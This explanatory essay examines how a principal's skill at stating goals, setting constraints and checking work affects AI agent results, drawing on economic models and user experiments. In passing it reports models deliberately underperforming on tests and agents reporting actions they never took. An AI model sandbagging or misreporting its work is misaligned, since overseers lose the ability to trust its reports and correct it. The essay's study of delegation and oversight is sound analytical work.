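# How a person's skill at delegating affects what AI agents achieve

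## What delegating a task to an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases, to carry out a task. The principal is the person who gives the agent the task and on whose behalf it acts. Economists use the same terms in principal-agent theory, which studies cases where one party acts for another and may have aims of its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, and holds that this transfer requires clear boundaries and clear intent.

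A person who asks a chatbot a question still has to act on the answer, but an agent acts itself and so makes choices the person would otherwise make. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, regard this as unavoidable because people delegate in ordinary language, such as "fix a piece of code", which leaves most of the steps unspecified. The agent has to interpret the request, plan the work, choose its actions and decide what to report. At any of these points it can do something the person did not want and still literally finish the task.

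Delegation skill is a person's ability to state goals, set constraints and check work so that an AI agent delivers what the person wanted. When two people give the same agent the same job and get very different results, a difference in this skill may be one reason.

### One job, two instructions

Suppose the owner of a small mail-order plant nursery has a customer database that has grown over fifteen years to 12,000 records. The owner gives an agent permission to edit it and types: "Clean up our customer database. It's full of duplicates and old entries."

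That might be enough for a colleague with ten years at the nursery, but the agent has to guess a good deal. Two records that share an email address could belong to one person who registered twice or to a married couple. When two records are merged, only one telephone number can be kept. "Old" might mean no order for two years, or for five, and some customers buy fruit trees once a decade. "Clean up" might mean delete or archive. If only one of a customer's two records notes that the customer refuses marketing mail, the merged record must either keep that note or drop it. The agent will make all of these choices, if only by default, and the owner may never learn that there were choices to make.

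A stronger instruction for the same job might run like this:

> We post the spring catalogue on 1 March and I want one copy to go to each household. Work on a copy of the customer database, not the live one. Treat two records as the same customer only if first name, surname and postcode all match. A shared email address isn't enough, because couples often share one. Then mark which customers live at the same address. Don't delete anything. Move people with no order since 2016 to an archive table. If either record in a merge is marked "no marketing", mark the merged record the same way. Don't contact any customers. If you find more than 100 pairs you can't decide on, stop and show me ten of them. When you finish, give me a list of every merge with the two original records side by side, and the number of orders on file before and after.

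Even with this instruction, the agent will merge the records of a father and son who share a name and a house, because they match on all three fields. No instruction of a sensible length covers every case, which is one reason why writing instructions is only part of the skill of delegating.

### Goals, constraints and checking

The specification is everything the principal tells the agent about the task's goal, context and limits. In *Management as AI superpower*, an essay on the blog One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick observes that many professions have invented their own paperwork for this, such as film directors' shot lists and the Marines' five-paragraph orders. Good examples contain much the same information: the aim and the reason for it, the limits of the delegated authority, what the finished work should look like, the outputs the principal needs along the way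 and at the end, and the checks to make before declaring the job finished.

Knowing the reason for a task helps the agent handle cases that the instruction doesn't cover. If it knows the clean-up is for a catalogue mailing, it has a basis for deciding what to do with a customer who has an email address but no postal address. That record is useless for the mailing but harmless in the database, so there is no reason to archive it.

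Stating a goal also involves working out what it is. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) compares a generative AI user to a manager, who has to formulate goals clearly, break them into tasks the team can understand, judge the output and adjust the plan. A reader commenting on Mollick's essay wrote that managers only think they know what they want, and that explaining an idea often makes them rethink it. The nursery owner may have first wanted "no duplicates" and then realized, while explaining about couples, that the real aim was one catalogue per house. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists what the agent should do differently next time among the things a user has to convey, along with the goal and the preferences it should respect.

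A constraint is a limit on how the agent may pursue the goal, such as a budget or a file it must not touch. An agent can reach the goal while breaking a constraint, for example by deleting 3,000 customers' records to produce a flawless mailing list. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that teams who build agents sort the possible actions into three tiers: those the agent may take alone, those it may propose but not execute until a human approves, and those it may never take. In the nursery's case, comparing records belongs in the first tier, the undecidable pairs in the second, and deleting records or writing to customers in the third. Arora and colleagues also ask for explicit stop conditions, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, because they regard "keep trying" as itself a decision about requirements. They have not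 yet tested the scheme on working systems, and they designed it for organisations, with a hospital ward as their main example, but one person with one agent can use it as a checklist.

How tight the constraints need to be depends a lot on whether the damage can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast deleting a database with flagging an entry in one, and want stricter limits on authority for the first. One simple constraint is to have the agent edit a copy. Almost any mistake is then recoverable until the owner puts the copy into use, so the owner can be vaguer about everything else. The parts of delegation skill can substitute for one another in this way, so it will be hard to measure any of them alone.

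Checking is the principal's work of finding out whether the result, or the agent's way of reaching it, is acceptable. After the short instruction, the agent might report that it has removed 2,140 duplicate and outdated records, and the owner would open the database and see a tidy table. Some errors would come to light anyway, such as a missed duplicate, because the household would get two catalogues and might telephone. A wrong merge is harder to notice, because a customer who receives no catalogue does not know that one was due. A lost "no marketing" note may lead to an angry letter months later, when nobody connects it with the clean-up. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) note in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* that people who delegate may lack the expertise or the time to review the changes, and so have to trust that the system has not introduced errors or deletions.

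The longer instruction gives the owner ways to check the work, though each check catches only some errors. Comparing the number of orders before and after would reveal lost orders, but not the merged father and son, since the son's orders would still exist under his father's record. To find that error, the owner needs the list of merges and a good idea of which ones to examine. If the agent made 900 merges and nine were wrong, a random sample of 50 would miss all nine about 60 percent of the time. The owner has a much better chance of catching one by thinking of fathers and sons and starting with merges where the two records have different dates of birth or mobile numbers. Mittal and colleagues list agents reporting actions they never took as one way delegation fails, so an order count that the owner runs is more reliable than one in the agent's summary.

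### Abilities that resemble delegation skill

Subject knowledge is the ability most closely related to skill at delegating. The nursery owner knows about the couples and the fruit trees, and an outside consultant does not. Mollick argues that this expertise improves every part of delegation because experts know what instructions to give and are better at spotting and correcting mistakes. That seems right but incomplete, because expertise can also make instructions worse. Drawing on research into aviation and medicine, Tomašev and colleagues warn that experienced people may misjudge what less experienced workers know and so leave necessary details out of their requests. An owner who has known for fifteen years that couples share an email address may not think to write it down. Some delegation skills also don't require subject knowledge, since a consultant who knows nothing about plants can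 still ask the agent for a list of doubtful cases before it changes anything.

General intelligence presumably helps with delegation, but Tankelevitch and colleagues single out narrower, metacognitive abilities, which concern how people monitor and control their own thinking. Examples include being aware of one's own goals and being only as confident in one's judgement as its quality warrants. A very intelligent person may still fail to notice that their instructions leave out something they had in mind. Tankelevitch and colleagues report that psychologists disagree about whether metacognitive abilities carry over from one field to another. If they do not, somebody could delegate database work well and travel bookings badly, and "delegation skill" would really be several different skills.

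Some people also know prompt tricks, the set phrases added to an instruction in the hope of better output. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) separates these from stating requirements. Software can add a role for the AI to play, or the words "think step by step", to anybody's prompt, but the person has to supply customised requirements because they are hard to predict. If the nursery owner opened the short instruction with "You are a world-class database administrator", the agent still couldn't tell whether to delete or archive.

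In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra coin the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it serves one's own objective. This covers setting goals and constraints, but delegation skill also includes checking the agent's work. The experiments and usage records in later sections offer evidence on how closely these abilities go together in real people.

### Why benchmarks do not show the difference

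Most standard tests of AI agents could not have revealed how much principals differ. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and testers usually give every system the same carefully written task and report one score per model. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experienced professionals write each request with its full context, put it through an average of five human reviews and asked other experts to grade the results. In *SWE-bench* (2023), every model starts from the same code and the same description of a problem in a public software project, and automated tests determine whether the repair counts as successful.

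In both cases, the benchmark's makers have done the principal's job, including the checking. Real descriptions of software problems are sometimes vague, and *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) reports that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team set out to correct this and other faults in a revised version, SWE-bench Verified. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys other successors, which add more programming languages, images and longer tasks. These changes test the model in new ways but still leave out the person delegating.

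A little algebra makes the point exact. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, write the score from a working session as

y = s_A + s_H + ε

where s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the skill of the human who works with it, and ε is random noise. If every agent gets the same instruction from the same author, s_H is one constant. It moves all the scores up or down together and cancels when anyone subtracts one model's score from another's. If instead many people take part and the researchers average over them, s_H ends up in the noise. Some researchers have a language model play the user, which brings back a conversation but tells them nothing about how real users differ.

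One weakness of the formula is that it assumes a skilled person adds the same number of points whichever agent they use. With a stronger agent, the person's skill might add fewer points because the agent needs less guidance, or more points because the agent makes better use of that guidance. A simple sum can't represent either possibility.

A fair comparison of models requires holding everything else constant. The resulting score describes what an agent does for someone with expert instructions and expert graders. The nursery owner has neither, so the score can mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast of the owner's results. Mittal and colleagues complain, from the user's side, that an agent can pass its developers' evaluations and still fail the person who delegated the work.

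### How much it matters, and who should make up for it

A person's skill at delegating may well matter more for some tasks than for others. Its importance may also change as agents improve, though it is not obvious in which direction. An agent that examines a database more thoroughly needs less explanation of what is in it. But agents now work for longer without supervision, and Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* that this gives users fewer chances to intervene and makes their first specification and later checks more important.

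The other question is who should make up for the skill where it is missing. Principals could learn it, or the assistant could supply some of what they leave out. Compensation here means anything an assistant does to make up for a weak specification or weak checking, such as asking questions, inferring intent or rewriting the prompt. Another reader of Mollick's essay thought it already out of date to expect people to write their instructions alone, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can interview the user, draft the instructions and make the first evaluation of the work.

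In the database example, an agent could search the records, find 400 pairs with one email address and two first names, and ask the owner about couples before merging anything. But nothing in the records indicates that the owner wants one catalogue per household, so the agent has to ask or guess. Asking takes up the owner's time, but if the agent guesses, it makes the decision for the owner, quite possibly without the owner noticing.

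## What formal models predict about the principal's skill

Principal-agent theory is mostly about conflicts of interest. As Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain in *Aligned with Whom?*, it takes the two parties' goals as given and analyzes which incentives will make, for example, an employee act in the employer's interest.

A bonus would not have helped the nursery owner. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they also cite laboratory studies in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. If an agent has no interests that conflict with the principal's, the hard part of delegating is telling it what to do, and the result depends on how well the principal does that.

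### The prompt as an incomplete contract

A perfect instruction would be what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent should do in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that contracts between people are usually incomplete, perhaps necessarily, and that the same is true of reward functions, the formulas developers use to define good behaviour for an AI system. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) draws the same parallel and concludes that AI agents are optimizers but that nobody can be sure what they are optimizing.

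Both papers are about the developer's contract with the AI. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra apply the idea to the user, treating the prompt as the contract. This contract is incomplete because the user can't foresee every contingency and because it is subjective. People write with a particular outcome in mind, and their traits and biases shape what they write, so different people will write different contracts for the same job.

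Imas, Lee and Misra call the resulting risk "specification hazard". The name recalls moral hazard, the economists' term for the risk that an agent will slack or cheat when the principal can't see its work. An employer facing moral hazard has a fair idea of what the employee wants, but under specification hazard the prompt only partly determines the agent's objective, and the principal can't inspect that objective. Changing the incentives does little good because the outcome depends on how closely the agent's reading of the prompt matches what the principal meant.

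How much harm an omission does depends on how the agent handles it. When people delegate to other people, custom, law and common sense fill most of the gaps. A temporary clerk asked to tidy a customer database knows not to sell the addresses. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* proposes research on AI that could fill gaps in a contract from these outside sources, as people do.

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models gap-filling mathematically. Each user's preference is a single number, and preferences across the population follow a normal distribution, which the AI knows from the start. Users choose how much to tell the AI, weighing how closely the output will match their preference against the effort of communicating. (*When to Ask a Question* (2026) also lets the AI ask questions, which take some effort to answer.) With no other information, the AI's safest guess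 is the average. A short prompt therefore loses little accuracy for a user with ordinary wishes and a lot for one with unusual wishes, even if the two write equally well. Some of the apparent difference in skill between two users may be a difference in how typical their preferences are.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* models an agent with limited resources whose objective includes only some of the features of the world that the principal cares about. Resources used on the other features don't advance that objective, so the agent has a reason to divert them. An owner who asked such an agent only for the cheapest possible catalogue mailing might get thin paper, bad printing and delivery in April. Language models have learned a good deal about what people ordinarily want, so most of the time they seem to guess at typical wishes instead. But if an agent did pursue a stated target single-mindedly,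 leaving something out of the prompt would do much more harm.

### Three steps at which delegation can fail

Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps. The principal has to identify goals that would lead to the desired actions, then convey those goals to the agent, which has to translate them into actions. If all three steps went perfectly, the agent would do what the principal wanted.

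Identifying the goal is difficult because people weigh many aims against each other without noticing, and an instruction that names only one can lead the agent to sacrifice the rest. Conveying the goal is also difficult. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared written prompts with choices as ways of communicating preferences. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the prompt that person had written. Ellis and Huang attribute this largely to people's difficulty in putting into a prompt the preferences that their choices revealed.

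The third step depends mostly on the agent, and the principal's part is to check. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer wants a résumé-screening system without racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The system learns to use names, addresses and schools instead, and its decisions are still biased. The developer may have conveyed his goal badly, since removing race from the data doesn't rule out discrimination, or the system may have translated it badly. Korinek and Balwit concede that the steps can't be cleanly separated, which will also make it hard to tell whether the user or the agent caused a failure.

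They add that an agent needs some discretion to be useful, because the principal delegates to it for its better knowledge or greater ability. An instruction that settled every detail would leave the agent nothing to contribute and would take the principal more time to write than the job was worth. How much effort to put into a prompt is therefore an economic question, which can be answered with a simple model.

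### Effort, skill and better models

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, ask what happens when people who differ in skill all get a better AI model. Let θ be the model's capacity to turn prompts into good output and s the user's skill at prompting, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let x be the effort that the user puts into writing and refining the prompt. The quality of the result is

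Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

With no effort the quality is zero. Each further unit of effort adds less than the one before, and quality never quite reaches its ceiling of 1, which might stand for an exact copy of a target picture. Effort costs k per unit, so the user chooses x to maximize Q − kx. One more unit adds θs·exp(−θsx) to quality, and the user should stop when that has fallen to the cost of the unit:

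θs·exp(−θsx) = k

Solving for x gives the best level of effort,

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

and putting x* back into the first equation gives the quality that the user ends up with,

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

All this holds only if θs is greater than k. Otherwise even the first unit of effort reduces the user's net benefit, so the user makes no effort.

Jahani and colleagues split the gain in quality from a better model into two parts. The model effect is the gain from running the old prompt on the new model. The prompting effect is the further change when the user adjusts their prompting effort to suit the new model.

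In an example where k = 0.1 and the user has a low skill of 0.2, the model's capacity rises from 0.75 to 1. Before the upgrade, θs is 0.15, so the best effort is ln(1.5)/0.15, or 2.70, and the quality is 1 − 0.1/0.15, or 0.33. After the upgrade, θs is 0.20, the best effort is 3.47 and the quality is 0.50. The old effort on the new model would have produced a quality of 0.418, so the model effect is 0.084 and the prompting effect is 0.082, each about half of the gain.

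For a user with a skill of 0.8, by contrast, quality rises from 0.83 to 0.875 but effort falls from 2.99 to 2.60. At the old level of effort, quality would have reached 0.908, so the prompting effect is −0.033. The user is still better off putting in less effort, because the effort saved is worth 0.039 (at 0.1 per unit), which is more than the quality given up.

The table compares these two cases with the same two users when effort is a tenth as burdensome. The model's capacity rises from 0.75 to 1 in every row.

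| Cost k | Skill s | Effort | Quality | Model effect | Prompting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.70 → 3.47 | 0.333 → 0.500 | +0.084 | +0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.99 → 2.60 | 0.833 → 0.875 | +0.075 | −0.033 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 18.05 → 14.98 | 0.933 → 0.950 | +0.040 | −0.023 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 6.82 → 5.48 | 0.983 → 0.988 | +0.012 | −0.008 |

Jahani and colleagues write that optimal effort rises as the model improves. Their equation gives that result only for some users. The slope of x* with respect to θ is

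[1 − ln(θs/k)] / (θ²s)

which is positive only while θs is less than e times k, or about 2.7k. Below that point, a better model makes each unit of effort more productive and the user responds by putting in more. Above it the result is already so near the ceiling that the user does better to save the trouble. Jahani and colleagues also assume that k is close to zero, since trying another prompt costs very little. But if k is close to zero, nearly everybody is above the threshold, and effort falls. In the table it falls for both users when k is 0.01.

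The paper's appendix gives the exact expression for the prompting effect of a small improvement, (k/θ²s)[1 − ln(θs/k)], which turns negative at the same threshold. It also derives how each effect changes the gap between weak and strong users. The model effect narrows the gap if θs is greater than e times k, about 2.7k, and the prompting effect widens it if θs is greater than e² times k, about 7.4k. Jahani and colleagues cover both conditions with the phrase "sufficiently small k". Their main text attributes the widening to strong users gaining further from adapting their prompts. But adapting raises quality only when θs is below 2.7k, so it can't raise quality for any user in the range where the prompting effect widens the gap. In that range, all users put less effort into their prompts and weak users lose more quality as a result, as in the last two rows of the table.

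With k at 0.1, the gap between the two users shrinks by 0.125, and 0.116 of that comes from the prompting effect, which was supposed to widen the gap. The equation is therefore a poor guide to how people change their prompts when models improve, and we need evidence to find out. In the accompanying experiments, described in a later section, people with the better image model did write longer prompts.

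The prediction about the total gap stands on firmer ground. For two users with skills s₁ and s₂, where s₂ is the higher, the difference in quality is

(k/θ)(1/s₁ − 1/s₂)

Raising θ from 0.75 to 1 cuts this gap by a quarter, regardless of the skills or the cost. In the example with k = 0.1, the gap falls from 0.50 to 0.375. The strong user is already close to the maximum and has little left to gain.

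This prediction depends on two assumptions. The first is that θs exceeds k for every user. If k = 0.1, a user with a skill of 0.08 makes no effort before or after the upgrade, so their quality stays at zero while the strong user's rises, and the gap grows.

The other assumption is the form of the equation. Jahani and colleagues also work out a version without a ceiling, Q = log(1 + (θ + s)x), in which effort does rise with the AI model's capacity and the gap still narrows. But this version adds capacity and skill together, so a better AI model can substitute for a skilled user. If the two are multiplied inside the logarithm instead, as in the first formal model, the best quality is log(θs/k). The gap between two users is then log(s₂/s₁), which doesn't depend on the AI model. Jahani and colleagues say that they chose these forms for illustration and that the results depend on how capacity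 and skill combine. So whether better AI makes a principal's skill matter less depends on whether the task has a ceiling and whether the AI can replace the skill or only multiply it, and algebra can't settle either point.

### Doing, delegating and checking

The user in the preceding model never has to find out whether the output is good. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models how workers check the output, but leaves out the prompt. A worker in an institution such as a hospital or a bank can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

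Let p_w be the worker's own chance of success, p_a the AI's, and φ the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches, which rises with the effort spent on checking. A worker who delegates and checks succeeds with probability

p_a + (1 − p_a) φ p_w

The first term covers the cases where the AI is right. The second covers those where the AI is wrong, the worker notices, and the worker's own attempt succeeds. The rest of the expression subtracts the effort of checking and, whenever the worker finds an error, the cost C_w of doing the task by hand.

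In their main example, Huang and colleagues set the worker's chance of success, p_w, at 0.75 and the AI's, p_a, at 0.65. The AI costs nothing to run. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, a difference of 14. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by 0.10, which lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4, but it saves C_w, the cost of doing the task by hand. A worker who can't check well will therefore delegate whenever C_w exceeds 1.4.

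Checking pays if the first bit of it brings in more than it costs:

(1 − p_a) × [14 p_w − C_w] × (errors caught per unit of checking) > (cost per unit of checking)

The bracketed term is the value of catching an error, which is the expected benefit of a second attempt minus its cost. Checking is therefore worth less if the AI seldom errs, if redoing the task is costly, or if the worker is bad at spotting mistakes. In the paper's example, a unit of checking costs 1. If doing the task by hand costs 2, the left-hand side is about 6 for a good checker, who would catch two thirds of the errors at full effort, and 0.6 for a poor checker, who would catch a sixth. Because 0.6 is less than the cost of checking, the poor checker rationally doesn't check at all.

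The institution counts costs and benefits differently. Huang and colleagues give it 14 for a success and −12 for a failure, and have it bear only 30 percent of the worker's costs. For a task that costs 2 by hand, the figures come out like this:

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it by hand | 0.75 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 0.65 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
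| Delegates and checks well | 0.80 | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The good checker picks the last row, and everybody gains. The poor checker's best option is the middle row, which is better for the worker than doing the job by hand but much worse for the institution. Before the AI arrived, both workers met the institution's minimum standard, which Huang and colleagues set at 6.4. Afterwards, the poor checker falls below it despite making no error in reasoning.

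The change can also be abrupt. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best share is either none or all, and a tiny difference in ability can switch a worker between the two. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the share delegated, some workers delegate only part, but those who are bad at checking still lose quality.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how the model could be fitted to data, using records of clinicians who diagnosed cases with and without an AI. One clinician matched the expert labels in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's output available, while the AI alone matched them in 14. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case and, by the model's estimate, caught only 9 percent of its errors. The pattern fits the theory, but it comes from one clinician and a difference of two cases, and Huang and colleagues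 do not present it as a test.

For someone like the nursery owner, who is both worker and institution, the conflict of interests disappears. In the model, access to AI then can't leave a person worse off, provided they know how good the AI is. But suppose the owner thinks the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time when the true figure is 65 percent. Unchecked delegation then seems to lose only 0.7 in success instead of 1.4, so it looks attractive for any task that would take more than 0.7 in effort by hand. On the paper's scale of working efficiency, which runs from 0 to 1, people now prefer unchecked delegation to doing the job themselves if they fall below 0.86, up from 0.72. An owner who can't check the AI's work and would need 1 in effort to do a task by hand will delegate it, expecting a payoff of 3.8 but getting 3.1. Doing it by hand would have brought 3.5.

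Overestimating the AI also makes checking look less worthwhile, because the owner expects fewer errors. Someone who underestimates the AI, putting its accuracy at 60 percent, will do by hand many tasks that were worth delegating. Calibration is therefore a separate part of delegation skill in the model. It is the match between a person's confidence in the AI and the AI's actual accuracy.

Much the same happens if the AI actually improves from 65 to 70 percent. An employee who is bad at checking and whose cost of doing the task by hand is 1 now switches to unchecked delegation. The value to the institution drops from 7.2 to 6.2 because a 70 percent AI has replaced a 75 percent human. The same upgrade improves a good checker's results. A better AI therefore widens the gap between users here, whereas it narrows the gap in the model of Jahani and colleagues.

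*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how skills develop over time. In one version of its model, highly skilled users can verify the AI's output perfectly, while low-skilled users cannot tell from the output whether it is right. For a range of parameter values, only the highly skilled users make an effort, because only they know where to direct it. In the long run, most people end up near the top or bottom of the skill scale. If everyone could verify equally well, effort would make up for a lack of skill.

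Jahani and colleagues leave out checking, and Huang and colleagues leave out the prompt, since in their main model the AI's chance of success, p_a, is the same whoever gives it the task. The simplest way to combine the models would be to let p_a rise with the quality of the person's prompt. That would shrink the factor 1 − p_a in the condition for checking, so people who write good instructions would have less reason to check. Anyone who counted only how often people check an agent's work could then mistake some of the best delegators for careless ones.

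## Experiments that give different people the same AI

Someone may get a better result from an agent than other people do because of skill at delegating, but also because of an easier task, a better agent or luck. One result per person isn't enough to tell which, so researchers who want to measure the person's contribution have each participant complete several tasks, using agents or questions that other participants also get.

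### Separating the person from the agent

Shao and colleagues built CollabSkill for this purpose. They hired 93 American freelancers with an average of 9.6 years' experience in their occupations and gave them tasks from those occupations. One task was to plan a four-day trip to a wedding in Istanbul and submit the itinerary as a workbook with a sheet for each day. For each task, they paired the worker at random with one of five agents, all current in early 2026: OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.2-Codex), Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3), Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork (both Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Manus 1.6 Lite. Two AI graders marked the submitted files from 0 to 100. The freelancers completed 386 sessions, or about four each.

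In the CollabSkill formula, a session's score is the agent's skill plus the worker's skill plus noise. Suppose Ann scores 85 with Codex and 80 with Manus, while Ben scores 70 with Manus. Ann's skill is part of both her scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and puts Codex 5 points ahead of Manus. Manus's skill cancels in the same way between Ann's 80 and Ben's 70, which puts Ann 10 points ahead of Ben. We can then predict that Ben would score 75 with Codex, which he has never used.

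Scores are noisy, so the software starts with the same guess for everybody and revises it with each session. If a score is higher than expected, the software raises its estimates of both the worker and the agent, and makes the larger change to the one it has less information about.

On average, the workers added almost nothing. Their sessions scored a mean of 78.6, while Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI scored between 77.2 and 79.4 when they did the tasks alone. But workers in the top quarter for estimated skill beat the same agent working alone 74 percent of the time, compared with only 27 percent for those in the bottom quarter.

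These two percentages exaggerate the difference, because Shao and colleagues sorted the workers by the same scores they compared with the agent's. Anybody who was lucky in four sessions ends up in the top quarter, and those same lucky scores tend to beat the agent's.

By a rough calculation, luck alone could produce a gap of 26 to 36 points between the top and bottom quarters of workers in how often they beat the unaided agent. The observed gap was 47 points (74 against 27 percent). The calculation assumes that all the workers were equally skilled, that each completed four sessions, and that every score, including the agent's, was a random draw from the same bell curve. The top quarter would then beat the agent about 68 percent of the time, and the bottom quarter about 32 percent. If half of the variation came from the difficulty of the task, which affects the worker and the agent alike,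 the figures would be 63 and 37 percent. Real differences in skill probably exist, but they are smaller than the observed gap suggests. Ranking the workers on half of their sessions and comparing them with the agent on the other half would prevent luck in the ranking from inflating the gap.

The formula also has no term for task difficulty. Since workers only got tasks from their own occupations, people in an occupation with hard tasks will look less skilled than they are. The formula may also count ease with the software as part of a worker's skill. Claude Code runs in a terminal, where the user types commands, and Claude Cowork puts the same model behind a graphical interface for people who don't program. Workers scored about two points higher with Cowork.

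The workers also received a full written prompt for each task, so someone else had already decided what the itinerary should contain and in what form. These decisions were the part of delegating that the nursery owner found hardest. CollabSkill mainly measures what people add to a good instruction or lose from it, so it may miss large differences in their ability to write one.

### Ability with AI and ability without it

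People who do well with AI may simply be good at the task. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tested this by reanalyzing 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Each correct answer earned ten cents.

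People working alone answered 55.5 percent of the questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71 percent, and Llama alone 39 percent. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. (In the paper's 2025 version, they estimated 29 and 23.) People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they weren't only copying its answers.

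To separate the two abilities, Riedl and Weidmann use a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The model estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. It also estimates two difficulties for each question, because some questions that are hard for people are easy with a chatbot. A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right, and a person one unit above it has a 73 percent chance. Because it accounts for difficulty, this model, unlike CollabSkill, doesn't overestimate the skill of someone who gets a run of easy questions.

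The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.34, so solo ability would account for only 12 percent (0.34 squared) of the variation in ability with AI. But three questions measure solo ability poorly, because the only possible scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, which would account for 41 percent. Riedl and Weidmann's most cautious estimate is that at least 38 percent of the variation in ability with AI is unrelated to solo ability.

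The algebra in the previous section could not settle whether better AI makes a person's skill matter less, and in these data the answer differs for the two abilities. Being good at the questions helped less than half as much with AI as without it. The part of people's ability with AI that was unrelated to their solo ability helped slightly more on questions the AI tended to get right. This second result compares easy and hard questions for the same AI, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when a better model replaces a worse one.

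AI also cut the variance in ability between people by 59 percent. Some of this reduction is an effect of the test, because people who already got most questions right had little room to improve.

Conversation seems to have been important for these gains. Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. People also varied widely in how readily they deferred to the AI. Someone who defers a lot will look skilled when the AI is usually right and unskilled when it is often wrong, so a person's score with one AI may be a bad guide to their score with another.

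### What the better users do

Shao and colleagues had an AI model read the log of each session and record which of eleven behaviours the worker showed. The behaviours came from Anthropic's AI Fluency Index and include clarifying the goal, giving examples of good work and checking facts. Sessions in which the worker showed more of these behaviours tended to score higher (r = 0.26). The correlation is very unlikely to be chance, but the number of behaviours explains about 7 percent of the variation in scores. The number of messages a worker sent had no detectable relation to the score (r = 0.05).

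Six of the eleven behaviours individually correlated with higher scores: stating who the output was for, giving preferences about tone, providing examples, telling the agent how to behave, clarifying the goal and specifying the format. All six are ways of telling the agent what the worker wants. The largest difference was for stating the audience. Sessions where the worker did so averaged 84.7, and the rest averaged 68.1.

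The correlation may partly show that it's better to pass on the full brief, so we can't conclude that a sentence about the audience is worth 16 points. The task prompts may already have named the audience and format. If so, a worker who pasted in the whole prompt could get credit for several behaviours at once, while one who paraphrased it in a line would get none.

Checking facts and challenging the agent's reasoning had no clear relation to the score, but they may still help. People check more when something looks wrong, so checking will be common in sessions that were already going badly, which can hide any benefit. The message count is also hard to interpret, because a worker may send twenty messages to improve a good result or to fix a bad one.

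Riedl and Weidmann looked for a more general ability behind good prompts. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what someone else knows and intends "theory of mind", and earlier research had found that it predicts how much people contribute to human teams. With an AI, it would mean keeping track of what the AI knows and can do, and writing prompts to suit. The nursery owner would show it by realizing that the agent can't know that couples share email addresses. Riedl and Weidmann used language models to score people's prompts for signs of this perspective-taking.

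People with higher scores did better with AI. Their scores had no clear relation to how well they did alone, but that estimate was also positive and very imprecise, so the difference between the two results is less certain than it seems. The evidence on the AI's responses is stronger. A person's perspective-taking on all the other questions predicted the quality of the response to the current one, whereas their solo ability didn't. The same person also got better responses on questions where they took the AI's perspective more than usual, which a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't explain.

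Still, the scores come from the prompts themselves. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified prompt might produce a better response whether or not the person writing it had thought about what the AI knew. This uncertainty hardly affects predictions of who will do well with AI, but it matters a good deal for training, because practice in taking the AI's perspective would help only if perspective-taking were the cause of the better responses.

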